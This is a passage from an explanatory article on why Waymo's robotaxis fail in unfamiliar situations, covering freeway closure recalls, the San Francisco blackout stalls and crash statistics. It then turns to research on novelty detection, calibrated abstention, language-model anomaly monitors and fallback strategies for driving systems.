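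*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, also reports Waymo's diagnosis that the system did not reliably keep following an officer's command while the officer was hidden. Waymo linked no other collision to this fault. It finished updating the software on 6 November and filed a recall for 4,488 vehicles on 19 November.

The car had recognised an unusual signal and obeyed it, and a test with single pictures could have checked only that. The last picture before the car moved off would have shown an apparently clear intersection, so "go" would have looked like the right answer. The command had been given earlier, so the system had to store it. The case loosely resembles the ARC-AGI-3 runs in which the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each move.

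### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's most persistent trouble has been with freeway lanes closed for roadworks. It opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025 (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). The spring cases below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn cases come from Tiền Phong.

| When (2026) | Cars that entered | What they drove past | Waymo's response |
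|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Signs that closed a ramp | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Cones between the open and closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles | Changed where and when the cars could operate |
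| 9 November | 3 | Cones | Added further restrictions |

Waymo said that in the May cases the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. If the second explanation is right, a car could have detected the cones and still driven between them because the software treated something in the car's own lane as the greater danger.

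Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential area.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. That date may refer to rides for the public.

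On 5 November, three driverless cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car met a traffic break on Interstate 280, where police cars were holding back the traffic behind them so that workers could clear debris. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. According to Freedom Bunker, it stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their cars.

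Most of these situations were new combinations of familiar things, such as police cars, slow traffic and roadworks. The traffic break is harder to classify. Drivers must stay behind the police cars even though no sign requires it and the road ahead is empty. If Waymo's system had learned that officers on foot can overrule a traffic light but not that moving patrol cars can close a whole road, the traffic break was close to a new rule for it.

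California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban covers tests as well as passenger service. The ban has no end date, but Waymo can still test with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, and on 19 November it recalled 4,488 vehicles because of the problem with closed lanes. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy, and its cars remained off the freeways.

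### Does it help to fix one situation at a time?

Parks counts the June recall as Waymo's sixth, so the two in November bring the total to eight. The first five concerned towed vehicles, utility poles, chains and gates, school buses and floods. NBC Washington reports at least seven low-speed crashes with chains and gates between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused injuries. Each recall and its remedy address a particular type of situation.

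Waymo attributes the autumn entries to unusual circumstances. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company describes the recalls as standard steps in improving its technology as it expands to "more complex driving environments". This view has some merit. Waymo updated its whole freeway fleet within two weeks in June, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. One would also expect a public list of faults from a company that monitors its cars closely and reports what it finds.

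This explanation does not fully account for the closed lanes, though. The exact layout of each closure may have been unusual, but roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving, and the June update was meant to address this problem. If the software had learned a general concept of a closed lane, it should have mattered little whether signs, cones or a parked patrol car marked the closure. The autumn cases suggest that the software had learned something narrower.

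Waymo's recall report lists 13 entries into closures in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These similar counts don't prove that the cars made little progress, because the report doesn't give the number of closures they handled correctly. For example, if the fleet had passed 1,000 closures in the spring and 2,000 in the autumn, its failure rate would have fallen from 1.3% to 0.55%.

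The entries also came in clusters. Five cars entered closed zones in Phoenix on 19 April, and all seven Bay Area entries happened on one day in May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so the 13 entries may reflect only a few distinct failures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* (2026) groups all 13 as one incident. If every car that reached a particular layout made the same mistake, the number of entries depends as much on the traffic that day as on how well the software generalises.

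A later software change could also have undone part of the improvement from the June fix, as happened with the school buses. No public evidence points to this, but if it happened, Waymo would need to retest old situations before each release. A fix that was too narrow would instead require more varied examples or a more general method.

Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants the latest fault repaired and evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV is in effect asking for general ability, but the last category is so broad that no finite set of tests could fully establish that the cars can handle it.

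### When the traffic lights went out

In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation left more than 137,000 customers without electricity and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights, and its cars are supposed to treat an intersection with dark lights as an all-way stop, where drivers take turns. Many instead stopped and waited for help from remote workers, who had far more requests than they could handle.

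According to GSMinfo, Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times that day, for a total of more than 50 hours. People had to remove about 60 cars from the roads by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and the crew heading to the substation fire lost several minutes moving another out of the way. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. Waymo suspended its service after the mayor demanded it.

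Each car faced a familiar situation with a known rule, but the scale was new because cars at hundreds of dark intersections requested help at the same time. It counts as a new combination, like a puzzle with known steps but far more of them than in training. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem.

Smaller disruptions have continued. San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded over 100 problems with Waymo cars, and police in Austin describe cars that failed to recognise funeral processions or drove into areas that officers had closed. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, says such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. The San Francisco mayor's office now believes that the cars work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones, and the city uses digital fences to keep them away from large events.

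### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It calculates the reduction from two rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human drivers' crashes per mile)

In December 2025 the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to BGR. Engadget quoted 92% in June 2026, and Rivers cites a September claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. A 95% reduction means one serious crash for every 20 that human drivers would have had. The rise from 91% to 95% means that the share of crashes that remain fell by almost half, from 9% to 5%, but the cities and the mileage also changed over that period.

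These are Waymo's own calculations. They count crashes regardless of fault, and the earlier objections to the human benchmark apply to them.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives some outside support for the trend. The newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. Both can be true if mileage grew faster than crashes. The analysis does not compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers.

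A good overall record also limits how badly the cars can do in unusual situations. In the earlier invented example, human drivers had 100 crashes, 5 of them in unusual situations. A fleet with a 95% reduction would have 5 crashes in total. Even if all 5 happened in unusual situations, the fleet would do no worse there than people. This is probably the best argument in Waymo's favour, but it depends on the assumed 5%. If only 1 in 100 human crashes happened in unusual situations, the fleet could still have five times as many crashes in those situations as people do.

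The crash rate also leaves out the 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn and the premature starts at school buses, because none of them caused a collision. A system that repeatedly speeds through roadworks cannot rely on luck to avoid hitting somebody over hundreds of millions of miles.

There is less evidence about freeways than the total mileage suggests. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025 and stopped for at least a month in 2026 before the current suspension. Most of the 271.3 million driverless miles Waymo had logged by the end of June must therefore come from other roads, where speeds are lower and a car that makes a mistake has more time to stop.

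Some serious cases are still under investigation. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries (Geo News, 2026). NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating. In November a crash between two Waymo cars in Phoenix sent three people to hospital, and nobody has yet established who was at fault.

### Other operators

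No other US company has a comparable public record, so recall counts are a poor way to rank companies. A fleet that drives more encounters more unusual situations, and a company that reports its faults in detail looks worse than one that reports little.

In the Cruise accident of 2023, as in the cases of the school buses and the hidden police officer, the car rightly stopped but then wrongly moved again. The causes differ, but each time the car had to stay still until something specific had changed.

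Texas Public Radio reports that Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November. Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since they launched in Austin in mid-2025. An injury rate can't be calculated from that claim without the number of driverless miles. The word "caused" may also exclude crashes that Tesla blames on others, while Waymo's comparison includes such crashes. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the vehicle launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. Amazon's Zoox also claims to be safer than human drivers.

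## Can a system tell that a situation is unfamiliar, and what should it do then?

When a car drives into a closed lane, its software must register that something is unusual before it can respond by slowing down or asking for help. Noticing an unfamiliar situation and coping with it are separate abilities. A system that generalises well may steer correctly around a strange vehicle without classifying it as strange. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the flood water but drove on. Similarly, the language model that was weakest at ordinary arithmetic word problems was the best at spotting impossible ones.

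### Why confidence can stay high

A classifier usually turns its internal scores s₁, …, s_K for K options into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(k) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

A classifier's probabilities add up to 100% whether or not any option fits. Suppose a classifier can only label photographs "dog" or "cat", and it gives one photograph a score of 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is then 95%. A photograph of a fox might get −5 for "dog" and −8 for "cat", which suggests that neither fits. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so the probability of "dog" is again 95%.

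*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in small language models that choose an answer from a numbered list. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights answered 73% of questions correctly on four reference tasks, but assigned only 28% of financial tweets to the correct topic out of 20. Its calibration error on the tweets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 58 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 86%.

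Developers can reduce inflated confidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the 95% in the example becomes 82%. Together with fine-tuning, this cut the small model's average calibration error on shifted data from 29 points to 9. But ranking its answers by confidence still worked poorly. On the tweets and on messages from bank customers, 30% to 60% of even its most confident answers (the top 5%) were wrong.

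A system can also be rightly confident about each object in a scene and still have no warning that the scene is unfamiliar. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Tesla cars that reacted to inactive traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. Even a perfect object detector would have been confident, because the objects really were traffic lights and stop signs. The mistake was about what they meant in that place. These scenes combine familiar parts in new ways, so checking each part separately will miss them.

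### Distance and disagreement

Another approach ignores the answer and measures how far the input is from earlier experience. A neural network converts each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, compare the embedding e of the current scene with the embeddings eᵢ of ordinary scenes that the robot has handled well. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

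s = −max (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the score rises as the best match gets worse. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for ordinary scenes, so about 5% of those scenes will also trigger it.

This method's weakness is that unfamiliar situations aren't necessarily difficult. An image-based version raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary simulated scenes when its collection covered the same routes, but on 57% when it didn't. Unfamiliar buildings and streets were enough to trigger an alarm. In the experiments by Saeed and colleagues, distance predicted wrong answers little or no better than chance (50%). A wrong answer had a larger distance than a right one in 54% of comparisons for the smaller model and 50% for a 4-billion-weight model.

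Detectors based on distance also miss changes that only show up across many cases. When Saeed and colleagues altered how often each answer was the correct one, every input still looked ordinary, and detectors based on confidence or distance detected at most 1% of the changes. A test that counted the model's recent answers detected 95% to 99%, after about 36 items. Similarly, if traffic lights were dark across a city, each one would be familiar, but a count across the fleet would show that something was wrong.

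Disagreement between several models is a third warning sign. Developers train M models separately and measure the spread of their predictions p₁, …, p_M around the average p̄:

variance = (1/M) · Σ (p_m − p̄)²

If five models put the probability of a clear lane at 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 20%, the average is 66% and the standard deviation is 30 points. A spread this wide is a good reason for caution. A car can also compare its camera readings with its laser scanner readings, or the readings from one moment with those from the next.

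Agreement between models is weaker evidence of safety. If three models each miss a hazard 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But models with similar training data may all make the same mistake, which would keep the figure near 10%. A single model's agreement with itself can also mislead. Saeed and colleagues asked the small model each question twice, with the options in a different order. It chose the same option 88% of the time on ordinary questions and 82% of the time when they had removed the correct option.

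### Abstention with a guaranteed error rate

A system that can decline to answer needs a threshold for doing so. SHIFT-JEV, the method that Saeed and colleagues propose, combines several signs of uncertainty into a risk score r(x) and answers only if the score is at most τ. What matters is then the error rate among the answers it gives:

R(τ) = P(wrong answer | r(x) ≤ τ)

To choose τ, the method splits a set of labelled cases in two. It uses the first half to fit the risk score and propose thresholds, then tests them on the second half, from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passes if a 90% upper confidence bound on R(τ) is below the target, for example 10%. The method stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the system declines every case.

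With no errors in n answered cases, the bound is about 2.3 / n, which is the earlier rule of three at 90% instead of 95% confidence. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes at least 22 correct answers and no errors. Certifying at most one error in 10,000 would take about 23,000, and labelled examples of unusual road scenes are scarce.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the later ones are exchangeable, meaning that a new case could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. Novelty violates exactly this assumption. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for a shift that the system has not seen, so they measured how often the rules failed. They ran 27 tests per model, made up of nine kinds of shifted data and three training runs, with a target error rate of 10%:

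| Rule for answering | Tests over the target, 0.6 / 4 billion weights | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability above a certified threshold | 15 / 5 | 43% / 56% |
| Learned uncertainty score below a certified threshold | 5 / 3 | 38% / 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 4 / 6 | 33% / 60% |

The learned score clearly helped the smaller model. The full method adds other signals and a stricter threshold for inputs that look unfamiliar, but these additions made little difference. With a target of 5%, it declined almost every shifted question. It declined only about 40% of the questions from which the researchers had removed the correct option, so it often answered when every option was wrong. The tests used small text models, not driving systems, but the limit on the guarantee applies to any system that learns its threshold from past cases.

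### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms if novelty is rare. Waymo's search for unusual scenes kept about 0.03% of the distance driven. If the same share of a million driving segments is novel, there are 300 novel segments. A detector that catches 99% of them and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest produces:

- 0.99 · 300 = 297 correct alarms
- 0.01 · 999,700 = 9,997 false alarms

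Only 297 of 10,294 alarms, or about 3%, are correct. In general, for a share π of novel cases, a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f,

P(novel | alarm) = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for half of the alarms to be correct. Catching the last 1% of novel cases would hardly change that share.

Whether 3% is good enough depends on how the system responds. One alarm in 35 is real, so a response is worthwhile if it prevents at least 35 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. Easing off the accelerator may well meet that standard, but a full stop on a freeway probably does not.

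### Language models as monitors

A language model's general knowledge could also help it detect odd scenes. Elhafsi and colleagues recreated the Tesla incidents in the CARLA simulator and added strange objects such as an elephant and an aeroplane. Twice per second, an object detector listed the objects in the camera's view, and a GPT-3.5-era model (text-davinci-003) assessed whether anything on the list could confuse the car. The prompt contained one solved example, so the test was not zero-shot in the sense used here.

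The model flagged 16 of 19 appearances of lights on a truck, 15 of 16 billboards and all 15 strange objects. A single alarm while the object was in view counted as a success. False alarms were a bigger problem than misses. On ordinary drives past working traffic lights, the model raised an alarm on 46% of observations, or about 55 alarms per minute.

Many of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that weren't there. With exact descriptions from the simulator, the language model flagged every odd scene, and its overall false-alarm rate fell from 22% to 8%. Merely rearranging the list of objects also reversed its answer in two examples that the researchers examined.

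Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, later gave GPT-4o images from the same set of simulated scenes. It raised false alarms on 3% of ordinary frames, but recognised only 30% of the frames with lights on a truck and 12% of those with a stop sign on a billboard. It recognised 62% of those with strange objects, which shows that an odd object is easier to notice than an odd combination of ordinary ones. These rates don't show that GPT-4o was worse than the older model, because counting single frames is stricter than counting whole appearances.

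Sinha and colleagues divide the work between two models. A fast detector compares embeddings and only decides whether a scene is unusual. A slower language model then decides whether it is dangerous. On the CARLA scenes, the fast method did at least as well as asking a large model directly:

| Detector | Odd scenes noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from a text description | 74% | 19% |
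| GPT-4V, from the image, with a chain of thought | 89% | 10% |
| Embeddings of the image (CLIP) | 86% | 5% |
| Embeddings of a text description (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |

The last row makes its detector look better than it is, because the detector received exact descriptions from the simulator. Even so, at a base rate of 0.03%, only 0.6% of its alarms would be correct.

The slower model can remove many false alarms. In a text-based test of unusual situations for an air taxi, GPT-4 with a chain of thought responded to 89% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the harmless ones. If it had the same rates on the 10,294 alarms in the earlier example, and all 297 novel segments among them were dangerous, it would keep 264 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The share of correct alarms would rise from 3% to 21%, but the model would also dismiss 33 real dangers.

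### Knowing when conditions are out of bounds

A driving system also has to detect when it leaves its operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed to operate in. Conditions outside that domain can still be familiar. Heavy snow, for example, may be outside the domain even if it is common in the training data.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general vision-language models can recognise such conditions zero-shot. They collected ten pictures for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs, weather and hazards such as a sign that is hard to read. Given a plain list of the concepts, GPT-4o found the right one in 40% of the pictures. The best prompt, which divided the list among five expert roles with detailed reasoning steps, raised this to 73% but required more than 24,000 tokens of text per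 picture.

Extra checking did not always help. Asking the model to reconsider its answers lowered the figure to 36%, and asking it to identify the type of road first lowered it to 22%, probably because an early mistake ruled out the right answer. With the best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, while the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and Molmo reached 67% and 45%.

Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car to rely on by itself, though useful for checking routes in advance. The pictures were mostly taken in daytime and showed each concept clearly, so the models would probably do worse in a moving car. The test also didn't count false alarms. On a second dataset with simpler categories, 18% of GPT-4o's detections and 29% of Gemini's were wrong. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

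### Slowing down and thinking on

Slowing down is often the best first response, because it gives the car more time and keeps other options open. If a car brakes at a rate a after a delay t, it needs a distance of

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds to reason about a scene. A car moving at 50 km/h would travel 43 metres during that delay and another 32 metres under moderate braking of 3 m/s², or 75 metres in all. At 20 km/h, the total would be 22 metres.

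GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds to answer, while the fast detector's embedding step took 0.03 seconds. To allow for this delay, Sinha and colleagues' controller continuously calculates several escape routes, such as a landing in a field or a car park for a delivery drone. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the controller makes only movements that keep those routes available until the language model answers. This slows the drone down, although the controller has no explicit rule for slowing. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the place that the language model chose. A planner that looked for an escape route only after the danger was clear succeeded in 15% of them.

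That 100% does not measure whether the model chose well, and it depends on an answer arriving within a fixed time. The researchers leave open what the drone should do if the answer is late. The method also assumes that engineers have defined safe places in advance. A drone can often hover or land in a field, but a car in a tunnel may have nowhere safe to stop.

### When stopping is unsafe

If a driving system can't continue, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, that carries less risk than the alternatives. Stopping at the kerb of a quiet street is nearly harmless, but stopping on a railway crossing, in rising water or just beyond a bend on a freeway can be more dangerous than driving on slowly. In the simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, every odd traffic light, stop sign or object made the car stop in an unsafe place, such as the middle of an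 intersection. Ünal and colleagues warn that a needless fallback in dense traffic is a hazard.

The car therefore has to interpret its surroundings well enough to choose a stopping place when that interpretation is already in doubt. Choosing where to stop is a narrower problem than interpreting the whole scene, which helps. A car that can't identify an object in its lane may still detect where the hard shoulder is and whether a vehicle is close behind. But if roadworks have closed the shoulder, the unfamiliar scene also affects the choice of where to stop.

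### Asking a person

A remote worker can supply common sense that the software lacks. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that the company's remote workers "provide guidance" but don't drive the cars (The Straits Times, *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help*, 2026). A company spokesperson said they mostly answer multiple-choice questions from the car (Blaze Media, *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its*, 2026). The car keeps acting on its own information while it waits (NDTV, *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*).

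This arrangement prevents a lost connection or a careless click from directly affecting the car's steering. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help, and a car that has mistaken a closed lane for an open one will not request it. The multiple-choice format also requires the car to offer a suitable option, or at least to let the worker reject all the options.

Some of the workers who advise cars remotely are in the Philippines, and Senator Edward Markey objected that their information could be out of date. Distance causes only part of the delay, since a person also needs time to understand the scene. Remote advice is therefore most useful to a car that has already stopped or is moving very slowly.

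The number of workers is another limit. Suppose each segment in the base-rate example lasts 20 seconds, every alarm goes to a worker, and each request takes 30 seconds. The 10,294 alarms would take 86 hours of work for about 5,600 hours of driving, which would keep one worker busy for every 65 cars. A fleet of 4,000 cars would keep 62 workers busy on average, so 100 workers would seem ample.

The average is a poor guide when many cars need help for the same reason. If a power cut makes 1,000 of those cars ask for help at once, the 38 spare workers, who can answer 76 requests per minute, take 13 minutes to reach the last car. Cars that get an answer may ask again at the next dark traffic light. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 overwhelmed Waymo's staff in this way. *When Waymo meets motorcades, DC could see the mother of all traffic* (Crilly, 2026) quotes an expert who predicts huge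 jams when driverless taxis meet official motorcades in Washington.

A company could shorten the queue by hiring more staff, but it would have to pay them to be idle most of the time. It could also raise the threshold at which cars ask for help, but then cars that should have asked would make more mistakes. When many cars face the same problem, such as a power cut, one worker could confirm it and change the instructions for the whole district, though a wrong answer would then affect every car there.

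Each car needs a default action until an answer arrives. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports on proposed federal standards meant to keep driverless taxis from blocking emergency crews. A car waiting for advice can comply with such a rule only if it recognises an approaching fire engine and can move out of the way on its own.
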